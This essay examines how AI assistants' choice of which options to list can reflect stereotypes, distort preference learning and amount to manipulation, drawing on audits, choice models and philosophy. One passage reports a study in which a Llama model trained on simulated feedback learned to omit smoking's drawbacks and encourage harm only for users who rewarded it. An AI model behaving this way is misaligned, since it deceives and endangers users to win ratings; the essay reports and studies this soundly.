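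Which group got the better answers often depended on the cue used to signal race or gender. A tester who used only one cue would have contradicted the result from most cues in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender. The kind of cue also changed the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled did.

One reason is that some cues are weak. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99 per cent of the time from a label stating their race, but only 9 to 36 per cent of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. Cues also carry other information, as when dialect changes the wording of the request. One of the small models never identified a user as Black from dialect but still answered requests in dialect differently.

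A finding about labels therefore doesn't show how a model treats someone whose name only suggests the same group. But an assistant with memory may have stored the label if the user once mentioned it.

### Real requests

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took 1.1 million real English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had written around the end of 2023. They had several of the company's models answer prompts like these with different first names for the user. Another language model then judged whether the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

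One request in a public set of chats was for 5 project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers varied with the user's name, but this difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

Across all prompts, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of answers, after subtracting the reverse cases. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks, and it exceeded 2 per cent when the oldest model wrote stories. Ratings for racial stereotypes were generally lower than those for gender stereotypes, except for restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The quality of the answers didn't differ significantly by gender or race.

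This is reassuring about names, but it doesn't refute the other audits. Many everyday requests leave little room for stereotypes, so an average over all of them can hide larger differences in advice. The measure also counts only harmful stereotypes, so it might miss a list that left out the brother for daughters but not for sons. Names are a weak signal of income, which had the clearest effects elsewhere. Changing the name on a stored message also doesn't capture differences in what people ask and how they write.

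None of these audits recorded what people then chose. Chen and colleagues estimate how restaurants' revenue would change, but they assume that a tenth of meals out follow the models' suggestions. The sponsored-book experiments show that an assistant's descriptions can change what people choose, though those models had instructions to sell.

### When is a different list good service?

If the daughter says she can spend £300 a week, the assistant has a good reason to leave out a live-in carer at £1,500, but her name is not a good reason to do so. Personalisation, in this sense, means responding to what a person needs or wants, while stereotyping means guessing this from her group. By this definition, the Chicago families' lists involved stereotyping, because the families had asked for the same things.

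Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against assistants using demographic clues. Using them might serve the average user better, but names are an unreliable guide to who someone is, so the assistant will guess wrong for many people.

Even an accurate generalisation about a group is a poor reason to leave an option out. Suppose that 60 per cent of daughters and 40 per cent of sons would consider taking their mother in. An assistant that suggested this only to daughters would show it to the 40 per cent of daughters who wouldn't consider it and omit it for the 40 per cent of sons who would. The omission is the worse mistake, because a daughter who doesn't want the option loses a few seconds reading it, whereas a son who would have wanted it may never consider it.

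Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by repeating their experiment with the same budget for everyone in a city, between $35 and $45 a head. If the differences had only reflected what people could afford, they should have disappeared. Of the 13 significant differences, 8 remained. The restaurants recommended to the richest people still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest.

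The researchers call the remaining differences bias. A budget is an upper limit, and richer people may be happier to spend all of it, which could justify the differences. But that is still a guess about taste, and the model could have asked users what they preferred.

An assistant could avoid such guesses by giving everyone who makes the same request the same list. This is the easiest rule to audit, but it ignores real differences in what people need, and everyone misses whatever the list omits. In the restaurant study, all five models left out the same 18.8 per cent of restaurants for all 320 people. If each model's omissions were independent, the expected share would be 2.0 per cent. A shared list also needs a default, and the GPT-4 housing audit suggests that a default can suit one group better than others.

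Alternatively, lists could differ only according to needs the user has stated. The school counselling results offer some support for this, since concrete facts left less room for stereotypes. This would disadvantage users who don't know what to mention or would rather not discuss their finances. Following a stated need can also narrow the list more than the user intended. When students asked Llama for universities accessible from where they lived, the average reputation score fell from 0.85 to 0.54. A student might accept that trade-off, but she would need to know about it first.

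A third approach is to widen people's opportunities by adding options that they may have ruled out or never heard of. For a student with little money, that could mean a leading university with full scholarships. The extra option takes up space on the list and can raise hopes that aren't met. If the assistant uses a student's background to decide who needs it, the assistant is again guessing from group membership, though for a better purpose. It could avoid that by mentioning scholarships to every student, but the added line would be of no use to those who don't need one.

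## What can an AI learn about people from choices among options it picked?

An assistant could learn what someone wants from what she and others chose in the past, instead of guessing from her background. Researchers call this preference inference. It depends on knowing which options people had, and an assistant's own lists may have left out the options they would have liked best.

The usual method starts with a formula for how people choose. The probability that someone chooses option *x* from menu *M* is

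exp(*b*·*u*(*x*)) / Σ exp(*b*·*u*(*y*)),

where the sum covers every option *y* on *M*. Here *u* is how much the person values an option, and *b* is how consistently she picks what she values. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, someone with a *b* of 0 picks it half the time, someone with a *b* of 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and someone with a *b* of 3 picks it 95 per cent of the time.

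A system can run the formula backwards to get values from choices:

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) = ln(*P*(*x*)/*P*(*y*))/*b*.

So if people choose one option three times as often as another, it is worth about 1.1/*b* more to them.

### Options outside the menu

Suppose 100 daughters choose from the assistant's four suggestions. Forty choose the care home, 30 sheltered housing, 20 a live-in carer and 10 moving their mother in. The assistant didn't suggest sharing the visits with a brother, so the value of that option isn't in the formula for this menu, and the choices fit any value equally well. If *b* is 1 and sharing the visits is worth 2 more than the care home, 75 per cent of these daughters would have chosen it had it been on the list. If it is worth 2 less, 5 per cent would have.

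A system can do better if it learns how much people value features, such as cost, and applies those values to options nobody has seen. But it can only learn how much people value a feature from choices between options that differ on it. All four suggestions provide someone within call at night, which adds the same amount to the value of each and cancels out of the formula. The system therefore can't learn from the daughters' choices how much they care about it.

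Other options on the menu can also distort the result. Suppose families split evenly between Elm House and Birch Court until the assistant adds Cedar Lodge as a decoy. Of those who still choose one of the original two, 60 per cent now pick Birch Court. The system would infer that Birch Court is worth ln(0.6/0.4)/*b*, or about 0.41/*b*, more than Elm House, although the families had no such preference before. If it then recommends Birch Court to families who never see Cedar Lodge, the decoy affects them too.

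*DeepHalo* (2026) uses a formula in which an option's value on a menu is its own value plus adjustments for the other options there. With this formula, a system could treat the two homes as equally good and attribute the 0.41/*b* to Cedar Lodge. To do this, it would need choices from menus without Cedar Lodge. It would also have to estimate many adjustments. For ten options, there are 90 for the effect of one option on another and 360 more for the effect of a pair of options on a third.

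### When nobody chooses an option

Companies that recommend films or products have long had trouble interpreting a missing click. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) says "we do not know why an item is unclicked". In the model in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019), someone clicks on an item only if she has seen it and it is relevant to her, so a missing click could mean that she didn't want the item or that she never saw it. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes systems that still count every unclicked item as unwanted.

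Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the assistant always suggests a care home but suggests sharing the visits in only 50. 250 people choose the care home and 20 choose sharing the visits. People were more likely to choose sharing the visits when it was suggested, since 40 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent for the care home. The totals make the care home look far more popular because the assistant suggested it more often.

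If the assistant looks only at how many people chose each suggestion and drops the less popular one, nobody will choose that one next month, which will seem to confirm that nobody wants it. Dividing by the number of people who saw each option makes the comparison fair only if those people were typical. The assistant may have suggested sharing the visits only to people who had mentioned a helpful brother. Once it stops making the suggestion, it can't calculate a new rate, because nobody sees the option.

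### Why menus must overlap

Suppose daughters see only options 1 and 2, and sons see only options 3 and 4. Seventy per cent of daughters choose 1 over 2, and 60 per cent of sons choose 3 over 4. Even if daughters and sons have the same tastes, we can't tell from these choices whether 1 is better than 3, because adding the same amount to the values of both 3 and 4 leaves the sons' predicted choices unchanged.

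One more menu can solve this. If some people choose between 1 and 3, and 55 per cent choose 1, the gaps are:

| Menu | Share choosing the first option | Value gap, times *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 and 4 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1 and 3 | 55% | 0.20 |

Option 2's value relative to option 4, again multiplied by *b*, is then 0.20 − 0.85 + 0.41 = −0.24. The formula predicts that 56 per cent of people would choose option 4 over option 2, although nobody has faced that choice.

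Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, uses the same pattern of four options to define when options are connected. She studies the sets of options people pay attention to, which an assistant's menus can influence but don't fully determine. She also proves that a lack of connection can be observed, because the total share of people choosing from one of the separate groups stays the same however much the options' features change. In the example, making option 4 much cheaper would never draw anyone away from options 1 or 2.

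Putting two options on the same menu isn't always enough to learn which one people prefer, because some people may notice only one of them. Suppose, in Komarova's two-option model, that 30 per cent of people notice only the care home, 10 per cent notice only the suggestion about sharing visits, and 60 per cent notice both. If people valued the two equally, 60 per cent would choose the care home (the 30 per cent who noticed only that, plus half of those who noticed both). So if 55 per cent choose it, people prefer sharing the visits. Assuming that everyone had noticed both would lead a system to the opposite conclusion. With three or more options, Komarova shows that opposite rankings can produce the same choice shares unless people's attention meets restrictive conditions.

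Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online. Together, these people faced every possible menu of the study's options, at three levels of difficulty. The standard model, in which people consider everything on the menu, did not fit the combined data from all three levels. It fit the easiest and hardest levels separately, but only if people's tastes changed with the difficulty. A model with limited attention could explain the choices with stable tastes. By its estimates, overlooking options may have led 24 per cent of people to choose badly at the hardest level and 4 per cent at the easiest.

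The standard model could therefore predict choices well and still get people's preferences wrong. But testing every menu would be difficult for an assistant, because the daughter's ten possibilities alone make 1,013 menus of two or more options.

### Which mistakes about the options do most harm?

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one with the flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

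The researchers simulated people choosing routes across a grid with patches of lava. A robot watched each choice, inferred how much the person minded lava and delay, and planned its own route. The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means that being wrong about those options helped the robot.

| The robot's mistake | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
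|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

When the person had the best option, the mistakes were harmless on average. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's real options with the assumed ones turns one mistake into the other and reverses its effect.

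The mistake in the last row was much worse, with a regret of 24.7 in one case. It can make a person's choice look like the worst one available, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the daughter is choosing between a care home and an even more expensive nursing home, and picks the care home to save money. A system that doesn't know about the nursing home, and assumes she also considered her brother and visiting carers, would see her pick the most expensive option and might infer that she doesn't mind paying more.

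The average of 2.059 is imprecise because it comes from 24 trials and a few extreme results. In every row, at least half the trials had a regret of zero or less. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person had many options, since this makes the worst mistake less likely, and checking with them where possible. But the peanut robot also assumed too many options, so this limits the damage rather than preventing it.

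Unlike the robot, an assistant knows what it listed, but it doesn't know what else the daughter had in mind or which suggestions she skipped. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors.

### Ratings of answers that share a gap

Companies also train assistants on human ratings. Typically, a person picks the best of two to four answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one picked. Here, the answers are the options. If neither of two answers mentions the daughter's brother, we can't tell from the rater's choice whether mentioning him would have been better.

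Other comparisons could fill this gap, for instance if some answers to similar questions suggested asking relatives. The problem is most serious when models keep leaving out the same thing, and there is good evidence that this happens with the values that answers express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. People varied widely in whether they preferred answers reflecting, for example, religious tradition or secular reasoning, while nearly all the models' answers in English leaned the same way.

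When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one expressed values that emphasise economic and physical security 30 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

The researchers then trained models on both kinds of answers. Models trained on the varied answers expressed the intended values better than the original models about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, while those trained on the ordinary answers did so about half the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment tested what a model can learn from a set of answers but didn't test what human raters would teach it.

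The study didn't cover courses of action, so the claim about the brother is an argument by analogy. But the reasoning is the same in both cases, and models do leave out the same options, as all five did in the restaurant audit.

### When the list changes what people want

Besides getting people's preferences wrong, an assistant can change the preferences it is trying to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues use the example of Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first push toward this at −100, but once it has changed him, he rates each further push at +100. After three pushes the total is +100, so a system that adds up his ratings as they come in would choose to change him.

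Going by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system then works to keep him one. Asking him again later may not help, since he'll say he likes things as they are. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system, and all of them either risk influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious. One allows only changes that every version of Bob would accept, but then the system may be unable to do anything.

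The daughter's preferences could change less dramatically. If every list she reads is about having someone there at night, she may start to worry more about nights and choose accordingly. The assistant would then record a preference it had helped create and use that preference to write her next list.

Training on feedback can also teach a model what to leave out. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model, Llama-3-8B, to get good ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings if they went ahead. The model learned to omit the drawbacks. In a separate test with simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who would reward it, even when those users made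 up 2 per cent of the total. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback on harmful actions was unrealistic, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

More recent papers argue that developers should plan for such changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that people form preferences partly through their conversations with AI systems, so satisfying a stated preference doesn't show that the system respected the person's own judgement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards its own aims and then appears to be serving their wishes. But a system that sticks closely to someone's past preferences will serve that person less and less well, according to *AI Value Alignment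 for Evolving Social Norms* (2026).

### Showing unlikely options and asking what is missing

The most direct remedy is to show some people options that the system wouldn't normally pick. If the system selects those people at random, they are typical, and it can fairly compare how often people choose each option. Adding options at random can also link menus that would otherwise share no options.

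The burden falls on the people who see these options. If an option would suit one person in 50, about 150 people would need to see it for a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them picks it, and it would be clutter for roughly 147 of them. The harm is greater if it replaces the live-in carer on the list, because someone may then lose the option she needed. That loss matters much more in a decision about a parent than in a choice of film.

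Raters could instead see deliberately varied answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, before the assistant tries any on users. They could also explain their choices. In an earlier set of ratings that Zhang and colleagues quote, one person wrote of a conversation that "it was missing asking me questions", which no choice between answers could have revealed. But writing explanations takes longer than picking an answer, and raters can only point out omissions they notice.

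The assistant could also ask the daughter what is missing from its list, but she can't name homesharing if she has never heard of it. A list of specific options to tick would help, but somebody has to choose what goes on it. In simulations, *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found that ignoring bias in which topics a system asks about made its later recommendations more lopsided, and correcting for the bias helped.

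It might be more useful for the assistant to ask which options she has already ruled out, and why. Her answer would separate the ones she dislikes from the ones she hasn't considered. But answering would take time, and she may not want to tell an assistant why she and her brother no longer speak.

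## When does choosing which options someone sees manipulate them?

Suppose the assistant never mentions carers who could visit the daughter's mother at home. It may have dropped them to save space, or because a care-home company paid its developer to keep them off the list. The daughter would read the same words in both cases, but most people would call only the paid omission manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Their accounts are easier to compare on five versions of the assistant's answer:

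- *Trimmed list.* The assistant picks the four options that seem most useful to her and drops the rest to keep the answer short.
- *Paid omission.* A care-home company pays the developer, which instructs the assistant not to mention visiting carers.
- *Protective omission.* The assistant leaves out rails and a fall alarm because the mother might fall at night with nobody there.
- *Decoy.* The assistant adds Cedar Lodge to a table of care homes to make Birch Court look like a bargain.
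- *Unintended skew.* The assistant omits every kind of care at home because its training text had much more about care homes. Nobody planned this or noticed it.

Every sentence in all five versions is true.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They call influence covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

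The paid omission fits this definition. The company gains only if the daughter doesn't think of visiting carers, and the fault-tree experiments showed that people allow poorly for what is missing from a list. The trimmed list also hides options from her, but it doesn't depend on that weakness, because its benefit is brevity, which remains even if she knows that other options exist. In the decoy version, she can see every home and fee, and only the reason for listing Cedar Lodge is hidden.

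Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects that some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his grown-up daughter to visit New York. The father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, a man competing for a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and keeps offering her drinks, making no secret of what he wants. An assistant could similarly tell the daughter considering home care for her mother that a loving child would never leave her mother alone at night. She might see what it was doing and still give up on home care.

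Klenk grants that defining manipulation as hidden influence has the big advantage of separating it from coercion and from acceptable influence. If someone can see the influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it. If they go along unwillingly, it looks more like coercion. Anyone who thinks manipulation can be visible needs another way to make these distinctions.

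### Influence that gets around someone's judgement

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of the book *Nudge*, describes manipulation in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) as influence that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Trickery is a common form but not the only one, and he doubts that any single definition covers every case.

In *Manipulation*, Sunstein separates manipulation from deception, which means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. One of his examples of deception is an airline ticket advertised at "just $199" when extra fees bring it to $299. The seller hasn't lied but has deceived the buyer by leaving out the fees. The paid omission could also count as deception if it makes the daughter believe there is no good way to look after her mother at home.

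Sunstein also thinks manipulation can be good, such as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. His mother lied to his father about a fatal brain tumour, saying the tests had found nothing serious, and Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong. The protective omission is similarly kind, but it takes a decision away from both the daughter, who never sees the option, and her mother, who might have preferred to take the risk.

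Robert Noggle, another philosopher, focuses on the mistakes that manipulation causes. According to *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025), Noggle's 1996 account holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, such as that beliefs should be true and relevant or that emotions should suit the situation. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so a man who tries to frighten you about something he sincerely thinks is dangerous isn't manipulating you, even if he is wrong. Noggle's newer book, also called *Manipulation*, still focuses on mistakes and covers nagging and emotional blackmail as well as tricks.

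### Influence that isn't meant to give reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he has since dropped the word "careless" because it made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones. He now calls it the indifference view. On this view, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to someone doesn't explain why the influencer chose that way of influencing her. For instance, people who share fake news to show which group they belong to often don't care whether it gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

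A friend might tell the daughter about a bad care home because the information bears on her decision, while a salesman might tell her the same story because it persuades nervous customers. On Klenk's view, only the salesman manipulates her, even though both tell her the same true fact.

### Verdicts on the five answers

The table applies these writers' definitions to lists of care options, which none of them discusses. It uses Noggle's 1996 account.

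| Version | Susser and co-authors | Sunstein | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed list | No | No | No | No, if the four were chosen to show her good reasons |
| Paid omission | Yes | Yes, or deception | Yes | Yes |
| Protective omission | Yes | Yes, but perhaps justified | Yes, if the developer thinks the option relevant | Yes |
| Decoy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unintended skew | No, if the hiding must be deliberate | Unclear | No | Depends on what the training rewarded |

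The accounts agree that the paid omission and the decoy are manipulation, and they mostly agree that the protective omission is too, which may surprise people who think of manipulators as selfish. Instead of omitting the fall alarm, the assistant could have protected the mother by including it and adding that help might take an hour to arrive. The daughter would then have known the reason for worrying and could have judged how much it mattered.

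Klenk's view is the strictest about leaving options out. If a developer caps answers at four options because short answers keep people chatting, and doesn't care which four people see, the list is manipulative on his view because the influence isn't aimed at giving reasons. On the other accounts, it would probably just be a poor list.

The accounts disagree most about the unintended skew, because they differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Scholars even disagree about what Susser and his co-authors meant. Graff reads them as requiring that someone intentionally hide the influence, whereas Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, list them among writers who pay too little attention to intentions.

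### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Ordinary language suggests that you can't manipulate someone without realising it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you hadn't realised you were doing it. But they also mention Kate Manne, who argues that people can manipulate others unwittingly.

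Graff accepts that the standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or a similar attitude, and concludes that they are unsuitable for analysing much online influence. He imagines Alice, who scrolls through photos of her friends at parties, feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. An algorithm chose that sequence because people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, she might have said yes in the same anxious mood, but he wouldn't have manipulated her.

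Graff looks for an intention in the company, its employees and the algorithm, and finds problems with each. Many philosophers think a company's intentions are really those of its members, and outsiders can't easily infer them from carefully managed public statements. Individual employees may not have foreseen what the system would do, and if so, they can't have intended it. It is also very controversial whether an algorithm has intentions.

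He therefore proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This makes the wrong a kind of negligence. A housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants is likewise to blame, whatever it intended.

Graff uses "autonomy" to mean that a person can act on good reasons and that her choices fit her wider commitments. He gives the example of someone with toothache who doesn't realise that a dentist could help. She has a good reason to go to the dentist, but she can't act on it. The daughter is in the same position if she has never heard of visiting carers and they would suit her mother. If she has also promised that her mother can stay in her own house, a list without home care makes that commitment harder to keep.

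Nys and Engelen attribute the intention to the company. They compare an online shop's design to a billboard, which has no intentions but is a tool that somebody made for a purpose. As evidence of that purpose, they cite Google's advice to app developers about maximising revenue. Graff replies that wanting revenue doesn't show an intention to manipulate, since a company can earn money honestly. This reply works against the Google evidence but not against the case of the paid omission, where the developer wrote an instruction to leave out visiting carers.

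Nys and Engelen also argue that definitions of manipulation that don't require intention cover too much. Yawning makes other people yawn without engaging their judgement, but nobody would call it manipulation. People also make many decisions on a hunch, so it may be wrong to assume they would have chosen more rationally without the influence.

Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees and that he only needs to show a risk. Exposing people to asbestos, for example, is wrong even if we can't prove who got cancer from it. But he adds that his argument works only if people are generally better placed to exercise autonomy without social media than with it. It is harder to claim that people are better placed without an assistant's list. The Oklahoma students missed most of the good parking ideas when they worked alone, so even a skewed list might leave the daughter better informed than no list.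 It would be fairer to compare the skewed list with the one the developer could have provided at reasonable cost.

Manipulation can also be defined without requiring intention. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, whose proposal Graff quotes, say that a behaviour is manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps explain why it occurs. By this test, Brandon's message wasn't manipulation, because he would have sent it whatever mood Alice was in. The algorithm's choice of photos could be, because it showed them to her because of their effect on people like her.

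On this test, the skew isn't manipulation if it comes only from the amount of training text about care homes. It could be manipulation if the assistant had learned to omit home care because people who read lists without it chose a care home and then rated the answer more highly. This happened with the small Llama model that learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking because users who went ahead and smoked rewarded it. Graff objects that usually nobody can explain why a neural network produced a given output. Researchers could explain the Llama model's behaviour because they had designed the rewards, but users of a commercial assistant rarely know how it was rewarded.

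These disputes matter less if the question is what a developer should do. In their introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk describe Anne Barnhill's advice to ask what worries people when they call something manipulative, instead of whether it fits the definition. The worry about the skew is that families don't hear about home care. On Graff's view, the developer's responsibility also grows once an audit finds the problem. The developer might have had no way to predict it before the audit, but doing nothing afterwards would leave a known risk in place.

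### Power over the agenda

Political scientists faced a similar problem long before AI assistants. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised researchers who measured power by seeing who won when a community made a decision. They argued that people also have power if they keep awkward matters from coming up for a decision. In one of their examples, a professor plans to attack an old policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal. Anyone who studied only the votes at that meeting would miss his objection.

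In the same way, a researcher who recorded only which of the four suggestions families chose would miss the assistant's biggest influence on them. Bachrach and Baratz also held that people can exercise this power without knowing it. This fits the unintended skew, since a developer can have power over what families consider without manipulating anyone.

Michael Levine and Charles Plott showed in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) that an agenda can steer a group even when the group considers every option. When their flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, they designed the sequence of votes to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. They also found that agendas influenced group choices in laboratory experiments.

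A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose the daughter, her brother and their mother rank three options like this:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Care home | Sheltered housing | Sharing the visits |
| Brother | Sheltered housing | Sharing the visits | Care home |
| Mother | Sharing the visits | Care home | Sheltered housing |

The family prefers, by two votes to one, the care home to sheltered housing, sheltered housing to sharing the visits, and sharing the visits to the care home. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. An assistant that suggested comparing the care home with sheltered housing first would lead them to share the visits. It could lead them to either of the other options by changing the order, without hiding anything or saying anything false.

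The order wouldn't matter in this way to one person with a consistent ranking, because her favourite wins every comparison. But she can still miss it if she has to choose between groups of options before she sees what is in them.

### When a short list helps someone choose

This doesn't mean assistants should list every option. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people who face too many complicated choices can lose their agency, meaning their ability to act effectively, but can lose their autonomy if someone else's system narrows the choices for them.

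The daughter could cope with ten options, and research on choice overload gives little reason to worry about a list that long. But if the assistant named every care home, agency and grant in her county, she might put off the decision until her mother fell again. In that case, a good short list would give her more control over what happens.

Koralus offers a way to tell when a default or a short list serves the person using it. A judgement is in what he calls *erotetic equilibrium* if it would stay the same whichever relevant questions the person went on to ask. In his example, someone who has stocked their fridge with care can grab whatever looks good, and would probably stand by that choice if they stopped to think about their health or the cost of going out. If they had filled the fridge with cake and champagne, they would be less likely to stand by their quick choices.

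By this standard, the trimmed list is fine if the daughter would still be happy with her choice after hearing about the other six options. The paid omission fails if one question about visiting carers would change her mind. The standard doesn't require endless searching. Koralus says that someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't wonder whether another table has even lovelier friends, although ignoring a better option once it was in front of them would be irrational.

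Sunstein has defended nudges, which steer people without removing any options, partly by arguing that some arrangement of choices is inevitable. Koralus thinks this argument is insufficient. He compares it to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew up without a plan. The daughter's list has to contain something, but that doesn't justify showing her the list a paying company prefers.

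### Disclosure, consent and asking for more

Susser argues that companies should develop such influence under "absolute transparency and a strict duty of care". But telling someone exactly which option was left out undoes the omission. If the assistant tells the daughter, "A care-home company pays us, so we have left out visiting carers," she now knows about visiting carers. Only a vague notice can leave her unaware of them.

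Koralus writes that if an AI system nudges everyone differently, the only warning that could apply to everyone is that it "may contain nudges in the public interest". He expects such a vague notice to be about as useless as a cookie banner. Personalisation also makes it hard for people to object together, because they haven't all seen the same thing. The sponsored-book experiment gives some support to his pessimism about notices, since labels and a warning made no statistically clear difference to what people chose.

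Decoys are different, because naming a decoy doesn't remove it. In trials, BIT's assistant told people that the print-only subscription was a decoy and still recommended the subscription the decoy made look better. Disclosure may therefore make a decoy's influence open without making it much weaker. For Susser and his co-authors, that openness could mean the influence is no longer manipulation. For Klenk, openness isn't enough, because the father's guilt trip was manipulative even though it was open from the start.

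Consent can matter more than disclosure in deciding whether leaving out an option is manipulative. If the daughter says, "Only show me arrangements with someone there at night," the assistant is following her instructions when it leaves out the fall alarm. She has to agree to a general rule, though, because asking her permission to omit a particular option would reveal it. She also has to understand the rule, and she wouldn't learn from a clause about "relevant partners" in the terms of service that she might never hear about home care. Her consent also doesn't stand in for that of her mother, who may not want to move.

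The chance to ask for more helps most with the trimmed list. If the daughter asks "What else?" and gets the other six options, the first answer only delayed them. With the skew, she might ask and still hear only about other kinds of residential care. A developer could also let the assistant mention visiting carers only when someone asks about other options. Users could then find them, but if few people ask, the care-home company would still get most of what it paid for. So the daughter's being able to ask for more doesn't excuse leaving out an option in the hope that she won't ask.

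### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus would prefer assistants that help people inquire. His example is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students know the main views and face the hard questions, but doesn't try to win them over. Students may finish the course without knowing what the tutor thinks. They can disagree with the tutor and still have learned a lot, because their own view has held up against the hard questions.

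An assistant like this might ask the daughter what her mother wants, what worries her most, and who else could help. The last question could remind her of her brother without the assistant recommending him. If she didn't know about sheltered housing, the assistant would also have to tell her about it, just as a tutor has to tell students about views they haven't heard of and can't only ask questions.

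Koralus's paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. The nearest test in the evidence so far is BIT's reflective assistant, which asked people questions and gave no sign of protecting them from the decoy. That assistant was an ordinary model with added instructions, so the result doesn't show that a system built to Koralus's design would fail, only that asking questions isn't enough. Koralus agrees, because a manipulator can phrase emotional pressure as a question. He therefore requires the system to aim at finding the truth and to leave users in control of how it works.

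Even an honest question can affect which options someone considers. Suppose sharing the visits would be worth 100 to the daughter, sheltered housing 80, the care home 60 and visiting carers 30. The assistant first asks whether her mother should stay in her own house or move. If the daughter judges each answer by the average of its options, staying scores 65 and moving scores 70, so she says "move" and ends up with sheltered housing (80) instead of sharing the visits (100).

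If the assistant had first asked whether the family could do the caring or someone else should, she would have compared sharing the visits, which scored 100, with the other three options, which averaged about 57, and chosen her best option. She could avoid the problem by judging each group by its best option, but she would have to know which options it contained before she answered.

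## What can AI take from a doctor's duty to disclose reasonable alternatives?

Even an assistant that asks good questions has to decide which options to name. Doctors face the same decision, and patients have sometimes sued over treatments they weren't told about. British courts have therefore had to decide which alternatives a doctor must mention. Their rules cover healthcare, so they don't legally bind AI assistants, but they can serve as a model.

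### The risk a doctor kept to herself

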